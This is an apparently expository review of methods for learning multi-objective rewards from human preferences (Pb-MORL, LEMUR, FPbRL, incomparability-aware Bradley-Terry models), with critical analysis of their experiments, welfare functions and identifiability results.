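The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues minimises (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness). In the example, the extra cluster lowers this score from 0.05 to 0. Because the denominator varies only between 1 and 2, the score gives much more weight to representativeness than to conciseness, and a perfect fit scores zero even if every person has a separate cluster.

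### Results against Pb-MORL

The experiments use a society of 15 simulated firefighters with five different sets of weights, and a society of 28 simulated drivers with 14 sets. The drivers' values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). One baseline learns only from the initial collection of answers and then trains a policy on the result. Pb-MORL does not form clusters, so the researchers assigned each person to whichever of 15 or 28 evenly spaced weight vectors best predicted their choices. The table shows averages over ten runs, with the hypervolume of the clusters' policies given as a share of the hypervolume that envelope Q-learning reached with the true reward.

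| Domain and measure | Initial answers only | Pb-MORL | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: coherence | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Firefighters: representativeness | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Firefighters: conciseness | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Firefighters: number of clusters | 2 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| Firefighters: hypervolume | 0% | 77% | 96% |
| Driving: coherence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Driving: representativeness | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
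| Driving: conciseness | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Driving: number of clusters | 1–5 | 5–9 | 4–6 |
| Driving: hypervolume | 39% | 97% | 95% |

For the firefighters, the baseline with only the initial answers predicted choices as well as Pb-MORL did, but its policies were much worse. At the worst weights, they fell short of the best achievable utility by 47 points, compared with 1.2 for Pb-MORL and 0.2 for the full method. The baseline's learned reward was accurate on trajectories like those in the initial collection, but not elsewhere in the environment. Asking about the agent's recent behaviour helps correct such errors.

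The full method's advantage over Pb-MORL is harder to judge. Its components reproduce the value labels better, as expected, since it trains on those labels directly. The test pairs also came from the same source as its initial collection, which Pb-MORL did not train on. The reported settings imply that the full method used about 4 million labels for the firefighters and 3 million for the drivers, while Pb-MORL received about 1.5 million and 0.9 million answers. The full method's questions are easier for people to answer, but each simulated firefighter had to give more than 250,000 labels.

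Even with so many error-free labels, the comfort component for the drivers predicted one label in four incorrectly. The researchers did not test noisy labels. A fifth of the trajectories in the initial collection came from a random policy, which makes the behaviour worse but adds no errors to the labels. During training, the algorithm treats each clear preference as 90% certain. The researchers introduced this to prevent overfitting, but it should also reduce the effect of a wrong label.

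### The price of readable components

The earlier study used real choices by 388 Swiss travellers, who each chose between two train routes nine times. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explained these choices by time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They worked out which route better served each value from the routes themselves, without asking the travellers. For example, they always labelled the cheaper route as more cost-efficient. The perfect coherence they report therefore shows that the networks learned the researchers' labelling rules, not that travellers agree about the values.

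| How the researchers fitted one model to all travellers | Choices reproduced | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, no value labels | 96.4% | About 0.5 or below |
| Value labels without priority | 89.5% | 0.64 for time, 0.90 for cost, 0.95 for comfort |
| Value labels with priority, components and weights together | 80.7% | 1 for all three |
| Components first, weights afterwards | 75.0% | 1 for all three |

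Learning the components and weights together scored almost six percentage points higher than learning them in sequence. Requiring the components to match the value labels lowered the score by up to 16 points. Memorisation may explain some of that gap, since the study does not mention a separate set of test choices.

Perfect coherence also did not guarantee that a component measured what its name suggests. The model with priority put 99% of its weight on comfort. The researchers had labelled a route as more comfortable only if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of the pairs, each route was better on one of these, so the labels did not constrain how the model ranked the two on comfort. The researchers suspect that this let the model fit choices that had little to do with comfort.

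With three clusters, the model reproduced 84.5% of choices. It grouped together about 262 travellers who cared mostly about comfort, 88 who favoured time and 38 who favoured cost. Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers were twice as common in the cost cluster as overall. Trip purpose was not an input to the model, so this is good evidence that the clusters reflect real differences between people. Methods that find groups without value labels need fewer answers, but someone then has to interpret their components.

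### When people disagree about what a value means

A shared reward vector requires people to mean nearly the same thing by each value. The researchers think such agreement is realistic in some fields, such as medicine, but not in every multicultural society. Even within one workplace, fairness could mean dividing the work equally or balancing give and take.

Suppose that 60% of passengers think staying behind the lorry (B) is safer than overtaking (A) by two points, because they worry about oncoming traffic. The other 40% think overtaking is safer by two points, because they worry about the lorry's load. Everyone answers with a precision of 1. Then 58% of the safety labels favour B, so the shared component scores B as only 0.31 points safer, which matches neither group's view.

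The learned weights then reflect the disagreement. Suppose all passengers have the same true weights, 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for safety, and agree that A is three points faster.

| What the passenger worries about | True utility of A minus B | True speed weight | Speed weight inferred with the shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming traffic | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The lorry's load | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.79 |

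The two groups have identical priorities and disagree about which manoeuvre is dangerous, yet the algorithm would put them in separate clusters and describe one as caring only about safety and the other as caring mainly about speed. The clusters would predict that the groups choose differently on this pair. But if both groups later agreed that some other manoeuvre was dangerous, the car might still perform it for the second group, because the algorithm would have underestimated how much that group cares about safety.

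Coherence would be only 0.58 for this pair, which is some warning. But it would be just as low if everyone agreed about safety and gave the wrong answer 42% of the time. Calculating coherence separately for each person would distinguish the two cases, because the shared component would match 88% of the first group's labels and only 12% of the second group's. The two-stage method provides no such warning, because experts supply the value labels and the agents never say what they mean by safety.

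Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future methods could learn a separate reward vector for each person. This would represent both views of the lorry correctly. However, each person would have to supply enough labels for every value, and the same weight on safety would no longer mean the same thing for two people.

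## Learning from several choosers who disagree

If each person has their own reward function, people don't need to agree about what safety means. *LEMUR* trains a separate reward model on each chooser's answers and combines the models' outputs into a vector with one entry per chooser. The agent then learns a set of policies that favour the choosers to different degrees.

### Objectives and choosers

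Each scripted chooser has a profile, a set of weights over the environment's built-in objectives, and her utility is the weighted sum of those objectives. The learned vector therefore contains the choosers' utilities rather than objectives such as speed or safety, and its length need not match the number of built-in objectives.

Suppose one passenger has weights of (0.5, 0.5) on speed and safety and another has (0.3, 0.7). Overtaking the lorry (A) gives them utilities of (2.5, 1.9), staying behind (B) gives (2.0, 2.4), and the compromise D gives (2.0, 2.0). D is on the Pareto front for speed and safety but not on the front for the two passengers' utilities, because B is just as good for the first passenger and better for the second. The range of trade-offs also shrinks, because the speed weight lies between 0.3 and 0.5 however the agent weighs the two passengers against each other. The set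 of policies may therefore contain nothing suitable for a new passenger whose speed weight is 0.8.

Anyone who knows both profiles can recover the native objectives from the passengers' utilities. Here, speed equals 3.5 times the first passenger's utility minus 2.5 times the second's, which for A is 8.75 − 4.75 = 4. This calculation magnifies errors, since an error of 0.1 in the first utility changes the speed estimate by 0.35. LEMUR doesn't need to recover the native objectives because each component only has to represent one person's overall utility, so the matrix ambiguity isn't a problem.

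### The training loop

The agent first explores without a task for 50,000 to 100,000 steps. It earns a bonus for reaching states far from those it has already visited, which produces a varied collection of behaviour.

The algorithm then draws pairs of 50-step segments from this collection and asks each chooser about them. As in Pb-MORL, every question comes with stated weights, but LEMUR draws these weights from near the chooser's own profile. With the published settings, about two-thirds of the questions for the second passenger would have a stated speed weight between 0.22 and 0.38. Her network outputs one number per native objective, and the algorithm uses her exact profile to turn these numbers into her utility.

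Six policies train at the same time, each weighting the choosers differently. They share one replay buffer, so each policy can learn from the others' experience. As in Pb-MORL, the algorithm recalculates every stored reward after each round of questions. In tests on a simulated running robot, removing the shared buffer reduced performance the most, while removing the recalculation reduced it only modestly.

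All the questions, even late in training, come from the initial exploration, so nobody judges the trained agent's behaviour. This is a weakness because a reward learned from an initial collection can be accurate on that collection and fail elsewhere, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found.

### Results on four simulated tasks

The main experiments use two error-free scripted choosers and five seeds per task. The tasks are landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), making simulated robots hop (Hopper) and run (Cheetah), and closing a drawer with a robot arm (MetaWorld). The table compares LEMUR with Pb-MORL and with FPbRL, a fairness method described below. The rank correlations are for individual states.

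| Task | Native objectives | Hypervolume: LEMUR, Pb-MORL, FPbRL | Rank correlation: LEMUR, Pb-MORL, FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 4 | 11,000; 10,900; 5,050 | Not reported |
| Hopper | 3 | 3.67 million; 2.27 million; 0.07 million | 0.945; 0.512; 0.648 |
| Cheetah | 2 | 48.6 million; 49.0 million; 0.77 million | 0.710; 0.701; 0.512 |
| MetaWorld | 2 | 2.40 million; 3.03 million; 2.90 million | 0.520; 0.231; 0.085 |

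LEMUR clearly beats Pb-MORL on Hopper, but on the other three tasks their hypervolumes are within one standard deviation of each other. A good ordering of states does not guarantee a good ordering of policies. On Hopper, FPbRL's learned reward ranked whole policies slightly better than LEMUR's, with a Kendall correlation of 0.933 against 0.914.

The profiles differ most on Hopper, where one chooser weights speed, height and low energy use at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). They hardly differ on LunarLander, where both choosers put 0.6 of their weight on progress towards the landing pad and disagree only about which engine's fuel matters more. *LEMUR* nevertheless describes one as caring about precise landings and the other about fuel.

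The researchers attribute Pb-MORL's weaker results to conflicting labels, because it trains one reward model on all the choosers' answers. But answers recorded with their weights need not conflict. If one passenger picks A under weights (0.5, 0.5) and another picks B under (0.3, 0.7), the true speed and safety rewards explain both choices. The weaker results could also come from a network with too few outputs. One passage describes the Pb-MORL network as having one output per chooser, which would not be enough for Hopper's three objectives, although another passage describes it as identical to LEMUR's.

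In the learning curves, LEMUR comes closest to an oracle, which is the same agent trained on the choosers' true utilities. For each chooser, the curves plot the best recent result from any of the six policies. In the driving example, a set containing A and B would score 2.5 for the first passenger and 2.4 for the second, although no single policy achieves both scores. Pb-MORL also has six policies, so comparing it with LEMUR is fair, but the methods that train only one policy are at a disadvantage.

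Two of those methods made no progress. One trained on a single reward model fitted to pooled answers, and the other, called utilitarian, trained on the average of the separately learned rewards. The researchers conclude that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms performance. However, LEMUR also combines them into one number for each of its policies, and averaging gives both choosers equal weight. The utilitarian agent's goal therefore lies between the goals of two policies that LEMUR trained successfully at the start of the weight adjustment. The agent's failure more likely comes from something else in the training, such as the lack of shared experience.

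MORAL improved early on LunarLander and Hopper, but on Hopper its returns peaked midway through training and then steadily fell. The researchers attribute this decline to its fixed reward components. They also report that its learned weights collapsed on Cheetah, so the weights may have contributed to the decline too.

### Robustness to noise, small budgets and more choosers

Most of the further tests use Cheetah, with two choosers whose profiles on speed and low effort are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Results from another of the paper's experiments suggest that the second chooser does not prefer a slow, efficient gait, although it is supposed to.

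In that experiment, the researchers trained a separate policy for each chooser and then averaged the parameters of the two networks. Averaging networks is evidently a poor way to reach a compromise. With equal weights, the averaged network scored 820 for the first chooser and 498 for the second. With 80% of the weight on the second chooser's policy, it scored 2,428 and 1,548.

The native objectives can be recovered from these returns using the profiles, as in the driving example. The 80% network earned about 4,189 for speed with an effort penalty of 213, and the halfway network earned 1,463 with a penalty of 146. The speed reward is so much larger that the cautious chooser, who puts a weight of 0.6 on low effort, also prefers the faster robot, whose weighted return is about three times as high. The two choosers therefore mostly want the same thing. Even a chooser with weights of (0.1, 0.9)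 would prefer the faster robot, by 227 to 15, so the weights mean little unless the reader knows the units of each objective.

That limits what the robustness tests can show:

- **Label flips.** The researchers flipped up to 15% of each chooser's answers at random. LEMUR's returns held up reasonably well, while Pb-MORL's deteriorated.
- **Smaller budgets.** They varied the budget from 260 to 5,200 questions per chooser. More questions gave better results, but 260 were enough for adequate policies.
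- **Stronger conflict.** With profiles as far apart as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), LEMUR stayed within 10% of the oracle. On Hopper, it reached 81–87% of the oracle's return with the standard profiles and 86–97% with more extreme ones.
- **More choosers.** With three and four choosers, the learned policies stayed close to the oracle.

The last test adds no objectives because Cheetah has only two, so a third chooser's utility is always a fixed combination of the first two. For example, a passenger with weights of (0.4, 0.6) has the average of the two earlier passengers' utilities. The test shows that several reward models can train side by side, but not that the method can handle three or four independent objectives. Flipping labels on Hopper, where the choosers disagree more, would also have been a harder test.

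### Choosers without a known profile

The standard version of LEMUR needs each profile as input, both to draw the weights for its questions and to compute the chooser's utility. A real passenger is unlikely to know her own weights that precisely.

An appendix to *LEMUR* tests a version without profiles. For each chooser, three ordinary reward networks learn a single number from her answers, and the rest of the method stays the same. On Cheetah, this version still improved steadily for both choosers, though its results were somewhat lower and varied more between runs. The researchers suspect that the varied weights prevent overfitting, but say they have not established this. The profile-free version seems more useful in practice, since people only have to say what they prefer.

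The test with people also used Cheetah. The two choosers were both authors on the paper and played assigned roles. They answered in eight rounds, and the agent trained for 60,000 steps after each. Both saw the same clips and could declare a tie or skip a pair. A policy trained only for the chooser who wanted speed took long, bounding strides, and one trained only for the chooser who wanted calm movement crouched and covered less ground. The researchers judged that a LEMUR policy balanced the two styles.

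Unlike the scripted choosers, these people wanted different things. But the evidence is a visual comparison of a few policies. They gave about 200 answers in half an hour. At that pace, the 3,900 answers per chooser in the standard Cheetah experiment could take each person almost ten hours.

### Welfare functions

Two passengers who share a car cannot each pick their favourite policy. A welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number, which can be used to choose a policy. The utilitarian function is the average utility, and maximising it can leave someone very badly off if others gain enough. The egalitarian function is the utility of the worst-off person, so gains to anyone else don't change it.

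The generalised Gini function is a compromise. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

φ(u) = α₁u₍₁₎ + α₂u₍₂₎ + … + αₘu₍ₘ₎, with α₁ > α₂ > … > αₘ > 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and u₍ₘ₎ the highest. The function has three properties that researchers commonly require. Raising one person's utility without lowering anyone else's always increases welfare (efficiency). Transferring utility from a better-off to a worse-off person also always increases it, if the transfer is smaller than the gap between them (equity, also called the Pigou-Dalton principle). Swapping two people's utilities does not change welfare (impartiality).

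Another family of welfare functions raises each utility to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give more weight to low utilities. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the Pigou-Dalton principle holds for every p below 1.

Researchers often treat each objective as a user, but fairness between objectives differs from fairness between people. The table uses Gini weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for both.

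| Trajectory | Speed and safety | Welfare across objectives | Passengers' utilities | Welfare across passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, overtake | (4, 1) | 1.75 | (2.5, 1.9) | 2.05 |
| B, stay behind | (1, 3) | 1.50 | (2.0, 2.4) | 2.10 |
| D, compromise | (2, 2) | 2.00 | (2.0, 2.0) | 2.00 |

Balancing speed against safety favours D. Yet neither passenger prefers D to B, and the second is clearly worse off with it.

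### Learning from choices that are already fair

FPbRL (fairness-induced preference-based reinforcement learning) builds the welfare function into the choices themselves. In Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the chooser picks segments according to their Gini welfare across the objectives. The likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model with φ in place of the weighted sum:

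P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[φ(Ĝ(A)) − φ(Ĝ(B))]))

Ĝ is the learned vector return. The algorithm alternates between collecting choices, fitting the reward vector and training one policy to maximise the Gini welfare of its average returns.

These choices provide little information about the separate components. Swapping two components leaves φ unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show which is speed and which is safety. If speed is the higher of the two in every segment, φ is a weighted sum with fixed weights, and the full matrix ambiguity returns. A network with two identical components, each proportional to overall welfare, would fit the choices perfectly. Only segments in which the order of the objectives changes can provide more information.

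Siddique and colleagues test FPbRL with scripted choosers on three tasks. In the first, the agent manages populations of sea otters and the abalones they eat. In the second, it collects gold, gems and stones on a 5 × 5 grid, where stones are worth 0.4 points and the others 1. In the third, it controls the traffic lights at a junction, and the waiting time on each of the four sides is a separate objective. There is one Gini weight per objective, starting at 1 and halving each time, so the traffic task uses 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛.

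Over at least five runs and 100 test trajectories, FPbRL had the highest welfare on all three tasks and the least variation between objectives. At the junction, total waiting time rose slightly, but no side had to wait very long. The baselines, ordinary preference-based learning and the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, were trained to achieve a high total. FPbRL was trained on the same welfare function used to score the results, so its higher welfare is not surprising. It is more informative that fairness reduced total performance only slightly.

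A journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), adds scripted choosers who are short-sighted, deviate from their preferences or give perturbed answers. It reports that FPbRL still learns efficient and impartial policies.

The choosers' goal differs slightly from the policy's, because choosers judge individual segments and the policy maximises the welfare of average returns. Suppose the car overtakes on 40% of trips and stays behind on the rest. Its average return is (2.2, 2.2), which has a welfare of 2.2, higher than that of D. But a chooser with the Gini weights in the table would prefer D to either outcome on a single trip.

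Random mixing also matters for a theorem in Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. According to the theorem, the fair policies for Gini and similar welfare functions belong to the convex coverage set, so methods based on weighted sums can find them. This is false when the only options are A, B and D, because D has the highest welfare but is never best under a weighted sum. If the car may mix A and B at random, the 40% mixture is fairer than D and is also a best policy for weights of (0.4, 0.6).

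### A fixed rule or a set of policies

In the LEMUR experiments, FPbRL made no progress on three of the four tasks. On MetaWorld it earned reasonable returns but never closed the drawer. *LEMUR* attributes these failures to FPbRL's fixed fairness rule, but its own tests suggest a different cause. When all six LEMUR policies maximised Gini welfare on Cheetah, they did about as well as with weighted sums. LEMUR and its oracle both learned far more slowly with PPO, the algorithm that FPbRL used on the robot tasks.

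The researchers also used Gini welfare to score single Cheetah runs, which avoids giving each chooser credit for a different policy. LEMUR's best compromise scored 4,886 and Pb-MORL's 3,313. It is unclear why the gap is so large when the two methods' hypervolumes and reward accuracy were almost equal.

A more serious problem is that a fixed rule must compare utilities between people, but choices leave the scale of each person's utility uncertain. If the first passenger's learned utilities come out half as large, she appears to be the worse-off passenger under every option. A's welfare becomes 1.41 and B's 1.35, so the "fair" choice switches from B to A although nobody's preferences have changed. With a set of policies, the same error only changes which passenger weights lead to A and which to B.

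The set does not settle the disagreement, however. LEMUR's evaluation lets each chooser take her favourite policy, which makes sense if everyone has their own car, but passengers who share one still need a rule, a vote or a negotiation. Learning separate rewards first lets them make this decision later and change it without answering new questions. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) shows that, once the method has estimated each party's reward, utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare (based on the product of utilities) all have the same statistical rate, so the choice between them is mainly ethical.

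Siddique, Li and Cao combine the two approaches by training one network to produce a fair policy for any set of Gini weights. If the objectives were speed and safety and only A, B and D were available, the network would select A for weights of up to two-thirds on the lower objective and D for larger weights. Users could choose how strongly to protect the objective with the lowest utility, but the utilities would still need a common scale.

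## Letting the chooser say that two options cannot be compared

So far the chooser has had to name a winner or, at most, declare a tie or skip the pair. Drago and colleagues also let the chooser answer "incomparable" when each option is better in some respect. Researchers usually discard such pairs, but Drago and colleagues use them to learn a reward vector from a single person's answers, without demonstrations, stated weights or a separate question for each objective.

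### Preferences with gaps

Standard utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a person comparing any two options either prefers one or finds them equally good. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the theory in the 1940s, had doubts about this assumption. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without it. In 2002 Efe Ok showed that, under certain conditions, a utility with several components can represent incomplete preferences. The person then prefers one option to another only if the first is at least as good on every component and better on at least one.

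Overtaking the lorry (A) returns (4, 1) for speed and safety, while staying behind (B) returns (1, 3). A passenger with fixed trade-off weights can always rank the two, but one with incomplete preferences prefers neither, because A is faster and B is safer.

This is different from finding A and B equally good. If two routes are equally good, making one slightly safer should make it the better choice. But if A's safety rises from 1 to 1.1, B is still safer and A is still faster, so the passenger remains undecided. The chooser therefore has four answers: the first option is better, it is worse, the two are equal, or they are incomparable.

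### Four scores

Let δ be the difference in vector return between the two options. The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score:

better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

worse: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2

equal: α

incomparable: γ × spread(δ) + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The spread is the square root of the summed squared deviations of the components from their average. With two objectives, it equals |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2. The parameter α describes how readily the chooser answers "equal", β how readily she answers "incomparable", and γ how sensitive she is to conflict. With one objective and only the answers "better" and "worse", the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

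The table uses α = 0.5, β = −0.5 and γ = 1.

| Difference (speed, safety) | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 59% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| (2, −2) | 7% | 7% | 12% | 74% |
| (3, −2), which is A against B | 7% | 2% | 7% | 84% |
| (0, 0) | 24% | 24% | 39% | 14% |
| (10, 0) | 17% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The last row is wrong. An option that is ten points faster and equally safe is better, yet the model predicts that the chooser will call the pair incomparable. This happens because the spread measures how unequal the advantages are, not whether they point in opposite directions. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, γ must be below about 0.71 to avoid this. At γ = 0.5, the chooser calls the faster option better 87% of the time, and "incomparable" is still the most likely answer for (2, −2). With three objectives, γ must lie between 0.31 and 0.61. With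 four or more, no value works, because γ must also be large enough to make "incomparable" the most likely answer when a single objective conflicts with all the others.

The model adds the components without trade-off weights, so a passenger who cares more about safety has a larger safety component. Doubling an objective and halving its weight therefore remains undetectable, and two people's learned vectors do not show whether their priorities differ. The number of objectives must also be known in advance. Drago and colleagues assume that an engineer knows which criteria matter and tells the chooser. Finding the smallest number of objectives that could explain a finite set of incomplete preferences is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

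### Why the loss has more than one valley

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex when utility is a weighted sum of known features, but it may not be convex once the chooser can call a pair incomparable. Suppose a passenger gives that answer for one pair. With the parameters in the table, her answer adds 0.30 to the loss if the difference is (2, −2) or (−2, 2), but 1.95 if it is (0, 0). Since (0, 0) is halfway between the other two points, a convex loss could not be higher there than at both of them.

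Drago and colleagues prove that no formula can avoid this if it meets four modest requirements. The most likely answer must be "better" when the first option is far ahead on everything, "worse" when it is far behind on everything, "equal" when the options do not differ, and "incomparable" when each option has large advantages over the other.

The proof uses a straight line from one extreme conflict, through (0, 0), to the opposite one. "Incomparable" is the most likely of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above a quarter and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex function that levels off at both ends of an infinite line must be constant, so the probability of "incomparable" must be the same all along the line. At (0, 0), "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable". If the probability of "equal" stayed above zero at either end, convexity would prevent it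 from being higher at (0, 0) than at that end, so it must fall to zero at both ends. "Better" and "worse" then make up the remaining probability at the ends, which makes their probabilities constant too. That leaves no probability for "equal" at (0, 0), where it should be the most likely answer.

In an earlier thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, Bianconi tried to keep the loss convex by giving "incomparable" a constant score. Under that model, (2, −2), (20, −20) and (0, 0) all produce the same answers. Bianconi fitted it to 5,000 answers from scripted choosers that followed either of two non-convex models. The average divergence between the true and fitted answer probabilities was 0.08 for one chooser and 0.13 for the other. For the two non-convex models, the divergence stayed below 0.01, even when each was fitted to answers generated by the other.

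### What more data does not fix

Drago and colleagues bound the gap between the chooser's true answer probabilities and the learned ones, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree. If the algorithm finds the global minimum of the loss, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. If the chooser does not follow the model, the learned probabilities instead approach the model's best approximation of the true ones, but the theorem does not establish whether the components are meaningful in that case.

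In practice an algorithm may stop in a valley that isn't the lowest. The bound then has an extra term that does not depend on N:

2γRΛ√(dk) × share of answers that are "incomparable"

Here R limits the size of the parameters, Λ limits how far apart two trajectories' features can be, and k is the number of features. The term allows for mistakes about which objective favours which option. For example, one component might stand for speed in some pairs and for safety in others. Each "incomparable" answer fits either reading, and correcting the mistake means passing through parameters that fit the answers worse.

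The extra term is very loose. With the settings of the two-objective grid world described below, it is about 200 times the share of "incomparable" answers. A model that always gave each of the four answers a 25% probability would have a gap of at most 1.39. The guarantee therefore improves on that model only if fewer than 0.7% of the answers are "incomparable", and such data contain hardly any information about conflict.

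With two objectives, one can find the lowest point by solving many convex problems. Each problem assumes, for every incomparable pair, which objective favours which option. For 1,000 incomparable pairs and two features, this takes at most 1,000 problems, but the limit rises to about 10⁴⁸ with 25 features, as in the grid world.

Ordinary optimisation may do much better than the bound suggests. Bianconi labelled all 44,850 pairs from 300 random trajectories in a small grid world with three objectives, and fitted each non-convex model ten times. For the model closest to the later one, the final loss was always between 5,201 and 5,205, though two fits with the same loss can have different reward vectors.

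### Two objectives and three objectives

The four probabilities depend on δ only through its sum and its spread, so a change to the reward vector that preserves both for every pair cannot be detected from any number of answers. Drago and colleagues prove that, when the comparisons are varied enough, the only other ambiguity is in γ. With 25 features, this requires at least 325 distinct feature differences, whereas 25 would be enough to fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

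With two objectives, only (3, −2) and (−2, 3) have a sum of 1 and the same spread, so unlimited data determine both components except for which one is speed and which is safety. Looking at a few trajectories is enough to settle that. This removes almost all of the arbitrary mixing of objectives by a matrix, which one person's ordinary choices cannot rule out.

The size of the conflict remains undetermined, because γ and the spread enter the model only as a product. If the analyst assumes a γ of 0.7 but the passenger's is really 0.35, the learned spread is half of what it should be. The difference between A and B then comes out as (1.75, −0.75) instead of (3, −2), though the two components still sum to 1.

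With three or more objectives, a continuous family of rotations preserves both the sum and the spread. Suppose one trajectory is three points faster than another and equal on safety and comfort, so the difference is (3, 0, 0). The difference (−1, 2, 2) has the same sum and spread, so the model assigns it the same four probabilities, even though the first trajectory would now be slower but safer and more comfortable. To get the second difference from the first, replace each component with twice the average of the three, minus the component itself. Applying this transformation to all pairs at once leaves the probabilities for every pair unchanged.

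Drago and colleagues suspect that four answers cannot identify more than a few objectives under any model, but their proof covers only this one. The favourable result for two objectives also depends on this model. If a chooser's sense of conflict does not follow the spread formula, the algorithm could find the wrong components.

### What survives for the Pareto front

The sum of the components is identified for any number of objectives. Weighting the learned components equally therefore always leads to the policy that the chooser would prefer if she had to choose, because her own weights are already part of the components. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can find this policy too, so letting her say that two options cannot be compared is worthwhile only if someone wants other trade-offs.

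With two objectives and an assumed γ at least as high as the true one, every policy that is best for some weights on the learned vector is also best for some weights on the true vector. If the assumed γ is correct, the two sets of policies are identical. If it is twice the true value, the policies at the extremes are lost, because a speed weight of 1 on the learned vector acts like a weight of 0.75 on the true one. The same distortion occurs when a passenger in Pb-MORL mixes her own equal weights into every answer.

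Guessing γ too low is worse than guessing it too high. If the assumed γ is half the true value, a learned speed weight of 1 acts like true weights of 1.5 on speed and −0.5 on safety, so the car would give up safety even when it gained no speed. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the high side. With two objectives, the guess never needs to exceed 0.71, because γ is below that for anyone who respects clear superiority.

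The problem is worse with three objectives. About 60% of possible weights, those close enough to equal, still give policies on the true front, but these may not be the policies the user asked for. Under the transformation above, someone who sets the weights to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to favour speed gets the best policy for about (0.17, 0.42, 0.42), which gives speed the least weight.

Towards the corners, the policy may not be on the front at all. Suppose a new driving style would improve speed and safety by 2.4 points each and comfort by 10. The transformed comfort component of this change is −0.13, so a car that puts all its weight on "comfort" rejects an improvement on every objective. Drago and colleagues prove that a rejected improvement can be worth up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective, here 2.5 points, on all three objectives at once, and that this limit cannot be lowered.

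These results assume unlimited data. The part of the error that more data can reduce shrinks only as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. Drago and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis would give a better rate.

### A grid-world illustration

The only experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid on which an agent moves for 20 steps. The first objective gives 1 point for each step in the bottom-right cell and −0.1 elsewhere. The second deducts 0.1 points for every row below the top one. The version with three objectives also has two obstacles, and its third objective deducts 0.5 points in cells next to them.

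In each of ten runs, Drago and colleagues collected 2,000 trajectories from an exploring agent and drew 5,000 pairs. A scripted chooser gave one answer for each pair, following the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and the algorithm was given the value of γ.

With two objectives, the method recovered the target reward almost exactly. The other reward correctly decreased from the top row to the bottom but was offset by a constant. With three objectives, the method did not fully separate the rewards. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in both other rewards, and the top-row reward also had a positive value at the target.

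This agrees with the theory, but the rewards are averages over ten runs. Before averaging, the researchers used the true rewards to put each run's components in the right order. Averaging could partly cancel rotations in opposite directions, so the components may have leaked into each other more in individual runs than in the averages. Drago and colleagues offer the experiment as an illustration and leave choosers who are irrational or do not follow the model to later work.

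### Conflict, confusion or carelessness

People may also say "incomparable" because a clip is unclear, the question is ambiguous or they weren't paying attention. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this and study only conflict between objectives. They cite psychology experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, but also when the options are similarly attractive. In another experiment, people who could put off the decision made more consistent choices than people who had to choose.

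McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested whether indecision means that two options are about equal. They asked 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependants. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while another group of 62 could also ask for a coin flip and did so in 30% of their answers.

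| Group and treatment of coin flips | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% |
| Coin flips allowed, then discarded | 89% |
| Coin flips allowed, each counted as half a vote for both patients | 77% |

Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient did not reproduce the forced group's result, as it should have if asking for a coin flip meant that the patients were equal. Discarding the coin flips did not reproduce it either. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who asked for a coin flip would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time if forced to choose, so they often leaned one way and still declined to decide. This supports separating "equal" from "incomparable", but it does not show that they declined because of conflict.

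McElfresh and colleagues give mathematical models for several other reasons someone may decline to choose, such as both options being poor or both being attractive. These reasons depend on how good the options are, but Drago and colleagues' model uses only the difference between them. If a passenger refuses to choose between two crashes, the algorithm will infer that each crash was better on a different objective.

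Indecision can arise even with a single objective. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (2020) also treats declining to choose as evidence of how hard a comparison is, but it derives the appeal of declining from a single value for each option.

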